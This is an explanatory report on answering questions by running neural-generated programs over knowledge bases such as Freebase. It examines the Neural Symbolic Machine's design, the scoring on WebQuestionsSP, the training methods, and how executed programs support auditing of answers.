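# Answering questions by running programs over a knowledge base, and what this does for auditability

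## Knowledge bases, programs and what it means to audit an answer

Knowledge base question answering means answering an ordinary-language question from a structured store of facts. One way to do it, called semantic parsing, is to translate the question into a short program, run the program against the store and return the result. Conventional software runs the program. The translation is the hard part, and since the 1990s researchers have trained statistical models, and later neural networks, to do it. The Neural Symbolic Machine of 2016 is the best-studied system of this kind for the purposes of this report, and language models that send queries to a database work similarly. Anyone can store such a program, read it and run it again, so the method is a good test case for how much an outsider can learn about a machine's answer from the record of how the machine got it.

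### A knowledge base with six facts

A knowledge base holds facts in a fixed vocabulary, usually as triples. A triple consists of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Symbolic Machines*, use (Abraham Lincoln, place of birth, Hodgenville) as their example. Numbers and dates count as entities too. It helps to picture the whole store as a graph, with entities as dots and relations as labelled arrows between them, and for that reason many people call it a knowledge graph. Here is a very small one, with rounded populations:

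| Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | country | US |
| Los Angeles | country | US |
| Chicago | country | US |
| New York City | population | 8.8 million |
| Los Angeles | population | 3.9 million |
| Chicago | population | 2.7 million |

The basic operation is the hop, which starts with a set of entities, follows one relation, and collects everything at the other end. A hop from a set *r* along a relation *p* in a knowledge base *K* gives the set of all *e₂* such that (*e₁*, *p*, *e₂*) is in *K* for some *e₁* in *r*. For example, a hop from {Chicago} along "country" gives {US}. A hop can also follow a relation in reverse, from {US} back along "country" to {New York City, Los Angeles, Chicago}.

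"Which cities are in the same country as Chicago?" takes two hops, from Chicago to the US and from the US back to the cities. The question does not name the US and the answer does not contain it, yet the route runs through it. An entity that joins two hops in this way is a bridge entity. (Chicago itself also comes back, and a careful program would strike it out.)

Now take "What is the largest city in the US?" As a program in words:

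1. Start with the entity US.
2. Collect every entity whose country is the US.
3. Of these, keep the one with the largest population.
4. Return it.

The denotation of a program, or of any part of one, is what it returns when it runs. The denotation of step 2 is the set of three cities, and that of step 3 is {New York City}. The program reflects two decisions that a reader can see and dispute. The first was to read "largest" as most populous, although it might have meant largest in area. The second was to treat everything whose country is the US as a city. That works for these six facts, but in any serious knowledge base rivers and companies have countries too, so a real program would need an extra step to filter for cities.

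Before step 1, the system has to match "US" in the question to the right entry in the store. This is called entity linking, and it can be difficult. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) reports that the phrase "United States" matched 231 different entities in its index. Its system also misread "Where did the battle of New Orleans start?" by linking to the city instead of the battle. The linker that Liang and colleagues used found about 94% of the entities from which the correct programs start. For the rest, the program starts from the wrong entity or has none to start from, and no later step can correct that.

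If the next census puts Los Angeles ahead of New York, an editor can change the population figures and the same program will return Los Angeles. If someone adds Mexico City, which has more people than New York, the answer stays the same because step 2 doesn't collect cities in Mexico. The program represents the question, and the facts are stored separately in the knowledge base. A language model that answers from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training, has no such separation, so nobody can update it by editing one line. Programs also handle large inputs more reliably. Liang and colleagues point out that learned versions of operations such as addition and sorting do not generalize perfectly to inputs larger than those seen in training, whereas ordinary code for the same operations works on inputs of any length.

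### From hand-labelled queries to Freebase

The early systems learned from examples in which a person had written out the correct program. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained a system called CHILL on sentences paired with database queries about US geography, and it did better than an existing parser that people had built by hand. The resources were tiny by later standards. Geoquery, the collection that grew around this work, has about 800 facts and 880 questions with their queries, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!*

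*Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2012; first published in 2005) used the same kind of supervision, but with programs written in lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The sentence "what states border texas" is labelled λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), meaning every x that is a state and borders Texas. The algorithm learned a grammar from these pairs of sentences and programs, and a probability for each way of parsing a sentence under that grammar.

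Berant and colleagues set out to remove two limits of this tradition, which needed expensive hand-written programs and worked only in small domains with few relations. Their knowledge base was Freebase, which then held 41 million non-numeric entities, 19,000 relations and 596 million triples. They trained the system on questions and answers with no programs attached. For each question, it built a couple of hundred candidate programs, ran them, and shifted probability towards those that returned the known answer. One pass over the training questions took about 600,000 queries.

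Most of the difficulty was in finding sensible candidates among 19,000 relations. The researchers gathered phrases from web text and matched each phrase to relations that connect the same pairs of entities. For example, "born in" and the place-of-birth relation both connect Barack Obama with Honolulu, so they probably mean the same thing. This method fails for a question like "What government does Chile have?", because "have" could refer to many relations. In such cases, the system proposed any relation whose types allowed it to link a country to a form of government. The researchers call this bridging, which is unrelated to bridge entities.

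On a set of 917 Freebase questions that other researchers had collected, the system answered 62% of the test questions correctly without ever having seen a correct program, against 59% for a rival trained on full programs. On WebQuestions, a harder set of 5,810 questions that the researchers drew from Google's search suggestions and paid crowd workers three cents a question to answer, it got 31.4% right. Training on answers saves labour, but an answer carries less information than a program, and a wrong program can produce the right answer by accident.

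Freebase no longer exists as a live service. A company called Metaweb launched it in 2007, and Google bought the company in 2010. In December 2014 Google decided to wind Freebase down in favour of Wikidata, a similar store hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. Douglas (2014), in *Announcement*, explained on Google's behalf that Wikidata was growing fast and was better suited to lead an open project. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015, when it held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016, *From Freebase to Wikidata*). Google announced the shutdown of Freebase's programming interfaces in May 2016. The last copy of the data can still be downloaded, though Google's *Data Dumps* page describes it as outdated and unmaintained. To read a program written for Freebase, it helps to know how the data is structured. A triple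 links only two things, so a fact with more parts, such as who held an office from when until when, gets an artificial entity in the middle, and a program has to go through that entity to reach the person or the date.

Researchers still used the frozen copy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, counted around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested systems on WebQSP, a revised version of WebQuestions, or on a harder dataset derived from WebQSP. Both datasets depend on Freebase.

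### Scoring an answer that is a set

Many questions have several correct answers, so a score has to allow for partly correct answers. Precision is the share of the returned entities that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct entities that the system returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Exact match, which some papers call accuracy, is one if the returned set is identical to the correct set and zero otherwise.

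Berant and colleagues adopted F1 for WebQuestions because of cases like "What movies does Taylor Lautner play in?" The true answer had 17 members, but the Freebase page that the crowd workers saw listed only 10. Suppose the official answer contains those 10 and a system returns all 17. Then:

- precision = 10/17 ≈ 0.59
- recall = 10/10 = 1
- F1 = (2 × 0.59 × 1)/(0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74
- exact match = 0

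The system in this example made no mistake, but it loses some credit under F1 and all credit under exact match because the official answer is incomplete.

Liang and colleagues report a precision of 67.3, a recall of 73.1 and an F1 of 66.8 for an earlier parser called STAGG. The F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of the other two figures, which is about 70, because the official script computes F1 for each question and then averages the results. A system that returns only one of ten correct films has perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 on that question, but an F1 of only 0.18. Enough lopsided answers like this pull the average F1 below both the average precision and the average recall.

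"Exact match" can also mean that either the program or the answer matched. The difference matters for auditing because a high score on answers is weaker evidence about programs than it appears. Zettlemoyer and Collins counted a sentence as correct when the whole logical form was correct, while Berant and colleagues, on the 917 questions, counted a question as correct when the answer matched. If someone was born and died in the same town, a program that looks up the place of birth will answer "Where did she die?" correctly, so it passes answer matching even though it is the wrong program. Program matching can also mislead, because a literal comparison can fail a program that means the same as the official version but applies its filters in a different order.

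Benchmark scores also depend on whether the official answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 benchmarks by hand and judged 52% of their WebQSP sample correct. That sample had 100 questions, so the true share could be ten points higher or lower. Some official answers are simply wrong, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are out of date. For "Who is the president of Peru now?" the official answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A correct program run on the frozen Freebase would presumably return Humala and be marked correct, while a language model with more recent knowledge would be marked wrong. A system can also fail an exact match by answering "Australian dollar" where the official answer is "AUD", although both name the same currency.

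### Readable, faithful, auditable

People who praise a system for showing its steps often have several qualities in mind. An explanation is readable if a person can follow it. It is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. It is sufficient for an audit if a third party can determine from the record what the system did, what data it used, and where it went wrong. Auditability is the degree to which a record allows this.

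A readable explanation may not be faithful to how an answer was produced. For example, a language model could produce "New York City" straight from its weights and then print a comparison of three populations that played no part in the answer. The comparison may be clear and every figure in it true, but it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. A complete log of the network's internal activations is faithful, but nobody can follow it. Programs can have a milder version of this problem. Freebase, for example, identifies Barack Obama as /m/02mjmr, and a reader can't understand a query full of such codes without looking them up.

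An executed program can be readable and faithful and still give a wrong answer, but a reader can use the program to find the mistake. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) uses tables from Wikipedia, including one that lists Summer Olympics with their host cities and countries. For the question "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?", the paper shows an incorrect candidate program that returns the year in the table's last row, 2012, instead of the correct answer, 2004. The program runs without an error, but a reader who compares it with the question can see that it never mentions Greece.

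Other faults do not show in the trace, the record of the program's operations with their inputs and results. A program that answers "Where was Lincoln born?" by following the place-of-birth relation to Hodgenville leaves a short, clear and faithful trace, but the trace does not show whether the triple is true. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues note that Freebase usually did not store where its facts came from, apart from a few kinds of data such as populations and unemployment rates. It did contain errors, and at one point classified Boston, the city in Massachusetts, as a person. Wikidata instead treats each statement as a claim, which may carry references and may contradict another claim. Freebase's final release did include a log of who or what entered each item and when, which Douglas (2016), in *So long and thanks for all the data!*, recommended to "anyone who really wants a forensic challenge".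 With that log an auditor could trace a bad triple to the account that entered it, but would usually find no source to check it against.

The Peruvian example shows a similar gap. If a trace ends in "Ollanta Humala" but omits the date of the data, an auditor cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a stale fact or a badly written program. Storing a source with every triple and logging which version of the knowledge base the program ran on would close both gaps.

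The trace accurately records how the program ran, but it doesn't explain why the neural network wrote that program and not another. For example, it doesn't show how the network came to interpret "largest" as most populous. The trace is still enough for many auditing purposes, because anyone can see that the program compares populations and judge whether the question called for that. An auditor needs other evidence to predict whether the same network will misinterpret the next question.

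## How a Neural Symbolic Machine writes and runs a program

The Neural Symbolic Machine has three parts, which Liang and colleagues call the "programmer", the "computer" and the "manager". The programmer is a neural network that takes in a question and writes a program. The computer is an interpreter, conventional software that runs the program against Freebase. The manager supplies questions and rewards during training. In the experiments, it consisted of a list of question–answer pairs and a rule that scored each finished program by the F1 of its answer. Once trained, the system answers questions using only the network and the interpreter.

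In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the neural network writes one short expression, the interpreter runs it immediately and saves the result under a name, and the network can use that name in the next expression. Some earlier neural parsers wrote the whole program before running any of it. In slides from 2016, Liang and colleagues object that this puts the entire burden on the neural network, and note that such parsers had worked only in domains with tiny vocabularies.

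### Four functions

The programs are in Lisp, a programming language in which each expression is a list in brackets, with the function name first and its arguments after it. A program is a series of these expressions followed by the word Return. Each argument is either a relation or a variable, which is a name, such as R1, for a saved set of entities. There are only four functions. In the table, *K* is the knowledge base, *r* is a saved set and *p* is a relation.

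| Expression | Set it returns | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (Hop *r* *p*) | {*e₂* : *e₁* ∈ *r* and (*e₁*, *p*, *e₂*) ∈ *K*} | Everything that *p* leads to from a member of *r* |
| (ArgMax *r* *p*) | {*e₁* ∈ *r* : for some (*e₁*, *p*, *v*) ∈ *K*, *v* ≥ *w* for every (*e′*, *p*, *w*) ∈ *K* with *e′* ∈ *r*} | The members of *r* with the largest value of *p* |
| (ArgMin *r* *p*) | The same, with *v* ≤ *w* | The members of *r* with the smallest value of *p* |
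| (Filter *r₁* *r₂* *p*) | {*e₁* ∈ *r₁* : (*e₁*, *p*, *e₂*) ∈ *K* for some *e₂* ∈ *r₂*} | The members of *r₁* that *p* links to a member of *r₂* |

The definitions of ArgMax and ArgMin here differ slightly from the published ones. The published formula compares a city's population only with other population figures for the same city, so every city with a population would pass. The version in the table compares it with the whole set, which is what the name implies and what the examples need. An auditor would do well to read the interpreter's code as well as the paper.

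Exact definitions also settle cases that "largest city" leaves ambiguous. If two cities tie, ArgMax returns both. It silently leaves out any city with no recorded population. If the knowledge base holds figures from several censuses, ArgMax uses the highest one for each city, so a city that has shrunk is ranked by an earlier, larger population.

Filter is easiest to understand from a real case. Liang and colleagues, in their 2017 conference slides, show the program that the system wrote for "what college did russell wilson go to?" With the relation names shortened, it is:

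```
(Hop v1 education)
(Hop v2 institution)
(Filter v3 v0 type)
```

Before the program starts, v1 holds Russell Wilson, an American football player, and v0 holds the entity College/University. The first line collects Wilson's education records, which become v2. The second finds the institutions listed in those records, which become v3. The third keeps only the institutions whose type is College/University, so it would remove a high school.

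The language has no loops, arithmetic or way to count. Liang and colleagues left out loops because most question-answering tasks of the time did not need them, and they point out that adding a function is easy. The small language makes the system's work easier to check, because a person needs only four definitions to read any program it can write.

### "Largest city in US", token by token

The network writes a program one token at a time, a token being a bracket, a function name, a variable or a relation. Liang and colleagues demonstrate this on the question "Largest city in US", with simplified relation names. The entity linker first matches "US" to its entry in Freebase, and the interpreter saves that entry as R1. The network then writes:

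```
(Hop R1 !CityIn)
(ArgMax R2 Population)
Return
```

The exclamation mark reverses a relation. CityIn leads from a city to its country, so !CityIn leads from a country to its cities. The program has eleven tokens, and the interpreter limits what the network may write at each one.

| Token | What the interpreter allows at this point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ( | An opening bracket or Return | |
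| Hop | A function name | |
| R1 | A variable, and only R1 exists | |
| !CityIn | A relation that leads somewhere from the US | |
| ) | Only a closing bracket, since Hop takes two arguments | The interpreter runs the expression and saves the list of US cities as R2 |
| ( | An opening bracket or Return | |
| ArgMax | A function name | |
| R2 | R1 or R2 | |
| Population | A relation that gives the entities in R2 a number or a date | |
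| ) | Only a closing bracket | The interpreter runs the expression and saves New York City as R3 |
| Return | An opening bracket or Return | The system returns the value of R3 |

Liang and colleagues state the rules for the function name, the variable and the relation in a Hop. The other rows follow from the grammar and the function definitions.

Three of the eleven tokens, R1 and the two closing brackets, are forced. Most of the rest are choices among a handful of options. The network could get the two relations wrong in thousands of ways, and they carry most of the program's meaning. If the network wrote Area instead of Population, the program would still run, but its answer would be based on a different reading of "largest".

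The final Return always gives the value of the last variable the system computed, so the network cannot give an answer other than the one its program produced.

### Code assistance

Liang and colleagues call the interpreter's restrictions code assistance, by analogy with the editors that programmers use, which suggest valid ways to complete a line. The restrictions take two forms. Syntax checks depend only on the shape of the program, for example that a function name must follow an opening bracket and that a variable must follow Hop. Semantic checks depend on the data. After "(Hop *r*", the interpreter looks up the entities in *r* and allows only the relations

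{*p* : (*e*, *p*, *e′*) ∈ *K* for some *e* ∈ *r* and some *e′*},

in other words those that lead from at least one of these entities to something. This is possible only because each expression runs as soon as it is complete. If the interpreter had not already fetched the cities in R2, it could not know which relations cities have.

The restriction takes effect at the point where the network turns its scores into probabilities. For each token *a* the network computes a score *s*(*a*), and if *A* is the set of tokens allowed at that step, the probability of writing *a* is

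P(*a*) = exp(*s*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*b*)), with the sum over all *b* in *A*,

and zero for any token outside *A*. A relation that makes no sense for the current entities therefore has no chance, however high the network scores it.

The graph has about 23,000 relations, and the semantic check cuts the options to fewer than 100 on average. A program with two expressions therefore has roughly 10,000 possible pairs of relations instead of 529 million. Liang and colleagues list code assistance first among the four ingredients behind their result. They do not report a run with the checks switched off, so it isn't clear how much code assistance adds to the final score. Without the checks, though, the network seems unlikely to have found correct programs among half a billion pairs with only about 3,000 training questions.

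The checks rule out meaningless expressions, but a program can pass them and still answer the wrong question. For example, the US has a population as well as cities, so (Hop R1 Population) is valid, but it would return the country's population even if the question was about its cities.

The semantic check can also make errors harder to audit. It allows a relation only if that relation leads somewhere from these particular entities, so a relation disappears from the list when the fact is missing. Suppose the knowledge base has a politician's place of birth but not her place of death, and someone asks where she died. The correct relation is not on the list, so once the network has written "(Hop R1", it has to pick another, which may well be place of birth. For the same reason, a Hop never returns an empty result, so the system gets no signal that anything is wrong. The trace looks exactly as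 it would if the network had misread the question. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to query the graph for the missing fact or have a log of which relations the interpreter allowed at that step.

### What the network holds and what the interpreter holds

A network that writes "R2" needs some way to know what R2 is for. It can't look at the contents, which may be a list of thousands of cities. Liang and colleagues solve this with a key-variable memory, in which each entry has a key, a name and a value. The key is an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can compute with. The value is the actual set of entities, and it stays in the interpreter. Liang and colleagues illustrate the keys with invented numbers:

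| Key (in the network) | Name (in both) | Value (in the interpreter) |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, −0.2, 0.3, …] | R1 | US |
| [0.8, 0.5, −0.3, …] | R2 | The list of US cities |

"Neural Symbolic Machines" compares the keys to the comments that programmers write beside their variables. A person might label R1 "entity extracted from the word after 'city in'". The key also describes what the variable holds, but in a form that only the network can use.

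The keys come from the hidden states of the network's encoder and decoder. The encoder reads the question word by word, and after each word it updates a hidden state of 50 numbers that summarises the question so far. The decoder starts from the encoder's last state and updates its own as it writes each token. The key for R1 is the average of the encoder's states over the words that name the entity. The key for R2 is the decoder's state at the moment it closes the bracket. From then on, "R2" is a token in the decoder's vocabulary, with its key as its embedding, and the decoder chooses among it, the function names and the relations. When a later step selects R2, training can adjust the earlier computation that produced the key, so the network learns to produce keys that lead it to select the right variable at the right time.

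Relations have embeddings too, built from the words in their names. A Freebase relation such as /people/person/parents consists of a domain, a type and a property. Liang and colleagues average ready-made word vectors for "people" and "person", append the vector for "parents", and let the network learn how to compress the result to 50 numbers. Since related words have similar vectors, a question about someone's mother starts out fairly close to the parents relation even if no training question used the word "mother". Leaving out these ready-made relation vectors lowered F1 by 2.7 points on the validation questions, which the researchers held back from training to compare versions of the system.

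The network has only about 80,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. It needs no embeddings for the tens of millions of entities in the graph, because it refers to entities only through variables. It doesn't receive their names either, because the same placeholder replaces every word of a linked name before the question reaches the encoder. For example, "who plays meg in family guy" becomes in effect "who plays X in X X". Liang and colleagues did this to stop the network from memorising a program for each entity, and it improved results on the validation questions by 2.0 points.

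The network never sees the names of entities, which makes it very hard for an answer to come from anywhere other than the graph. A large language model may well have learned that Mila Kunis plays Meg, and could produce her name without looking anything up. This network can answer only by writing a program that returns the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the system got its answer, because of how the parts fit together rather than anything the network learned in training.

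The network is not quite separate from the values, however, because code assistance uses them to determine which relations the network can write. For example, it allows place of birth if R1 is a person but not if R1 is a country. This lets through a little information about the entity, but only as a restriction on the next token.

### Where exactness ends

The interpreter's result depends only on the program and the copy of the graph it runs on. Anyone with the same copy can rerun the program without the neural network, inspect R2, count the cities, and confirm that none has a larger population than New York. The copy has to be the same because a program that works on the last public release of Freebase could return something else on the graph Liang and colleagues used. To fit that release in memory, they removed most relations that don't concern the outside world and all relations whose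 values are text.

The saved variables also show errors made before the program began. Liang and colleagues tested the system on WebQuestionsSP, a benchmark that includes the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?" Zhang and colleagues criticise this question because the name fits a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* and several athletes. A trace shows which George Wilson the system used, because R1 contains that person's identifier, but not which one the questioner meant.

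The network's choice of each token is harder to audit. It comes from multiplying and adding lists of 50 numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could look up. A log could record that the network gave Population a probability of 0.6 and Area 0.3, which would help an auditor find the uncertain decisions. But it would not show what in the question led to those probabilities, or whether the network would have chosen Area if the question had said "biggest". To find out, someone would have to try that wording.

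Execution is exact, so a correct program always gives the answer that the graph supports. Whether the program is correct depends on a few choices that the neural network has learned to make, mostly about which relation to use, and on the entity linker, which misses the right starting entity about 6% of the time.

### The test on WebQuestionsSP

Yih, Richardson and colleagues introduced WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2016). They wrote a correct query for each question in WebQuestions that Freebase could answer, which left 3,098 questions for training and 1,639 for testing. Liang and colleagues used the answers but not the queries. Their graph had 82 million nodes and 417 million edges.

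The best earlier system was STAGG, which builds a query in stages. It picks an entity from the question, then a chain of relations from that entity to the answer, then any further conditions, scoring the candidates as it goes. Yih and colleagues trained it twice, once on answers alone and once on the full queries.

| System | Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
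| STAGG | Answers | 67.3 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 58.8 |
| Neural Symbolic Machine | Answers | 70.8 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| STAGG | Full queries | 70.9 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 63.9 |

Liang and colleagues say that their new system closes half the gap between training on answers and training on full queries. That is about right for F1, which measures how closely answers match the official ones on average. The system closes 2.2 points of the 4.9-point gap on that measure. On exact match, which counts only completely correct answers, it closes only 0.7 points of a 5.1-point gap. That difference is about eleven questions out of 1,639 and could easily be luck.

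The Neural Symbolic Machine did slightly better than STAGG from the same kind of training data and, more impressively, people had to build less of it by hand. It has neither the nine hand-written rules for deciding when to add a condition nor the ten hand-designed features that Liang and colleagues count in STAGG.

### Mostly one-step programs

Liang and colleagues also report how long the generated programs were, and how well each length did.

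| Expressions in the program | Share of programs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 62.9% | 73.5 |
| 2 | 29.8% | 59.9 |
| 3 | 6.9% | 70.3 |

The table only weakly supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that performance "doesn't decrease much" with program length and that the system is therefore good at combining operations. F1 falls by almost 14 points from one expression to two. It recovers at three, but Liang and colleagues explain that the three-expression programs use a narrower set of relations and mostly answer a few types of question, such as who plays a character in a show or which college someone attended. The network could do well on these by learning a few templates. The table also groups results by the length of the program the network generated, which may not be the length the question needed.

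*Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) reports that 65.5% of questions in the WebQSP benchmark need only one hop and the other 34.5% need two. *KG-TRACES* (2025) reports almost the same split for the test questions. In Complex WebQuestions, a harder dataset derived from WebQSP, both papers report that about a fifth of the questions need three or more hops.

Even two hops may cover only one fact, because Freebase puts artificial entities in the middle of facts with more than two parts. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021), which calls these entities compound value types, gives the example of Jeff Probst's marriage to Shelley Wright in 1996. Getting from Probst to Wright takes two hops, although most people would call "Jeff Probst married Shelley Wright" one fact. *TimeMachine* (2015), which builds timelines from Freebase, avoids the same problem by merging the two links between an actor and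 a film into one.

The program that finds Russell Wilson's college has three expressions, but the first two read a single education record and the third checks that the institution is a college. By contrast, a program that answers "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" has to combine two independent facts through a real bridge entity, Texas.

Most of WebQSP's two-hop questions are probably like Wilson's. Yih and colleagues collected their queries through an interface where annotators chose one entity from the question, one relationship between that entity and the answer, and any extra conditions. Only about 3% of the questions needed a query that didn't fit this form. The researchers call many of the questions "simple", and in a trial on 50 questions, an expert took an average of 21 seconds to label each one.

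The test therefore shows that a network can learn from answers alone to pick the right relation out of thousands, and that code assistance makes this feasible on a graph the size of Freebase. It provides much less evidence about long programs. The architecture allows them, since each expression can start from the result of the previous one, but the benchmark rarely required them.

### Intermediate results as weights

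Two systems from the same period also answered questions by composing operations, but they stored intermediate results differently. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) works with tables of numbers. It represents a selection of rows by giving every row a weight between 0 and 1. At each step during training, it applies every operation and combines the results, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that operation.

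The three cities in the small knowledge base above, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, have populations of 8.8, 3.9 and 2.7 million. Halfway through training on the question "How many cities have more than 3 million people?", the network might put a weight of 0.7 on "greater than 3 million" and 0.3 on "less than 3 million". New York and Los Angeles then each get a weight of 0.7, and Chicago gets 0.3. The count is the sum of these weights, 1.7, and the correct answer is 2. If the weight on "greater" rises to 0.8 and the weight on "less" falls to 0.2, the count becomes 1.8, which is closer. Because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the answer, backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, can use calculus to work out which way to adjust every parameter. The system therefore never has to search through programs one at a time.

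Neural Programmer blends operations and columns during training, but afterwards it picks the most probable operation and column at each step, so it too produces a program that a person can read. It was 99% accurate on tables with ten columns, even though more than a third of the question templates were not in its training data. But the questions were synthetic and the largest tables had 120 rows.

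The second system keeps its weights even when it answers. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, describe a dynamic neural module network, which assembles small neural networks into a plan for each question. For "What cities are in Georgia?" the plan is:

```
(and find[city]
     (relate[in] lookup[Georgia]))
```

Here lookup puts all the weight on Georgia, relate moves it to the things in Georgia, find spreads weight over cities, and "and" multiplies the two sets of weights. The plan reads like one of Liang and colleagues' programs, but it is much less useful to an auditor because the module network learns find and relate, whereas Hop has a fixed definition in the Neural Symbolic Machine. Andreas and colleagues remark in a footnote that "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown". A reader can see that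 the plan uses relate[in] but cannot tell whether that module has learned "in", "near" or some mixture that happened to fit the training data. The test data was also small, with 263 questions about ten geographical environments. The network answered 54% of them correctly, against 48% for a purely logical parser.

Liang and colleagues argue that weights of this kind cannot work on a knowledge base like Freebase, and the arithmetic supports this, at least for a direct application of the method. Storing a weight for each of 82 million nodes takes about 330 megabytes at four bytes a number, for just one intermediate result of one question. A blended hop would have to follow all 23,000 relations at once, so it could touch all 417 million edges. The module network also needs a list of features for each entity, which would take about 16 gigabytes at 50 numbers per entity. The results would also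 be less precise, because the find and relate modules give every entity at least a little weight. If 82 million irrelevant entities each get a hundred-millionth of the total weight, together they hold 82% of it.

The Neural Symbolic Machine avoids all this because R2 is a list of the cities, and a hop from it touches only the edges attached to those cities. However, backpropagation no longer works from end to end. A program that uses the wrong relation returns the wrong set, and the set doesn't show which way to adjust the network's parameters. So the network has to try whole programs and learn from the reward each one earns.

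## Learning from answers alone, and programs that are right by accident

Backpropagation measures how much the error would change if each parameter of a network changed very slightly. In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the error usually would not change at all. Suppose that for "Largest city in US" the network gives Area a probability of 0.6 and Population 0.4. If a small adjustment raises Population to 0.41, the network still writes Area, the interpreter still returns the same wrong city, and the error stays the same. The error changes only when Population overtakes Area, and then it jumps, so backpropagation usually cannot show how to adjust the parameters.

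The probabilities, however, change smoothly. If the network picked between the two relations at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it would be right 40% of the time before the adjustment and 41% after it. Training can therefore aim to raise the average reward over all the programs the network might write, because that average has a slope.

### REINFORCE, with F1 as the reward

Liang and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Each token counts as an action, and the only reward is the F1 of the finished program's answer. If *x* is a question, *z* a program and θ the network's parameters, the quantity to maximise is

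J(θ) = Σₓ Σ_z P(*z* | *x*) · F1(*x*, *z*)

and its gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σₓ Σ_z P(*z* | *x*) · [F1(*x*, *z*) − B(*x*)] · ∇ log P(*z* | *x*).

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make program *z* more probable. Backpropagation can compute it because it involves only the network, not the interpreter. The number in front determines how far to move. B(*x*) is the average reward for the question, so programs with above-average reward become more probable and those with below-average reward become less probable.

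For example, suppose a question asks which films someone directed, and she also acted in some of them. If three programs have invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

| Relation the program follows | Probability | F1 | Probability × (F1 − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films acted in | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| Place of birth | 0.3 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Films directed | 0.1 | 1 | +0.06 |

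Training pushes the half-right program up as much as the right one, because the half-right program is six times as probable. As the network improves and the average reward passes 0.5, the half-right program falls below average and training starts to push it down. Rewards of this kind are still in use. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) uses a variant of F1 as the reward for training a language-model agent.

There are too many possible programs to sum over them all, so Liang and colleagues use beam search, which builds several programs at once and keeps only the *k* most probable partial programs after each token. For REINFORCE they set *k* to 5.

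Training is hard to start because an untrained network gives every good program a tiny probability. If all five candidates get zero reward, the average is zero too, and the parameters don't change. A larger beam is more likely to contain a good program, but it takes longer, and a program with a probability of one in 100,000 produces a correspondingly small update. REINFORCE on its own reached an F1 of only 47.8 on the 620 validation questions.

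### Keeping the best program found so far

Iterative maximum likelihood gets around the slow start by treating the best program found so far as if a person had written it:

1. For each training question, generate candidates with a beam of 100 and run them.
2. Store the program with the highest F1, or the shortest of these if there is a tie. Leave the question out if nothing scored above zero.
3. Train the network for 20 passes to write the stored programs.
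4. Search again with the improved network, and repeat until the results settle, usually after five to eight rounds.

As the network improves, it finds better programs, which improve it further. Liang and colleagues also started with easy programs. For the first ten rounds they allowed only Hop and at most two expressions. Then they added Filter and a third expression, but restricted Hop to relations that had appeared in the best programs so far. This raised the average F1 of the best programs found from 78.5 to 89.5. The paper doesn't mention ArgMax in either stage, so the stored program for a question about the largest or first of something probably ignored that word.

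Iterative maximum likelihood reached 60.1 on the validation questions, well above REINFORCE, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it trains the network only on programs to imitate, never on complete programs to avoid, so the network often confuses similar relations such as parents, siblings and children.

The other weakness is that the stored program may be wrong. If someone died in the town where she was born, a program that looks up her place of birth gets the same F1 on "Where did she die?" as one that looks up her place of death. The two programs are also the same length, so nothing in the procedure favours the right one. In the published algorithm, a new program replaces the stored one only if its reward is higher, so the first one found may well stay. If that is the wrong one, the network is trained to write "place of birth" in response to "die". A program that returns the right answer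 but does not express what the question means is called spurious.

In their final method, Liang and colleagues first run iterative maximum likelihood. They then keep the stored programs but discard the trained network and start REINFORCE with a fresh one, because continuing from the trained parameters gave worse results. For each question, they scale the probabilities of the programs in the beam to add up to 0.9 and give the remaining α = 0.1 to the best program found so far. If that program had a probability of 0.001 in the beam, its weight becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1009, about a hundred times as much. The program therefore keeps influencing training, and the network still learns from the failures of the other four.

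| Training method | F1 on training questions | F1 on validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 55.1 | 47.8 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 68.6 | 60.1 |
| Both combined | 83.0 | 67.2 |

Queries took most of the computing time. One trainer updated the network while 100 processes wrote programs and sent them to 50 servers that held the graph. The network was so small that a graphics processor hardly sped it up.

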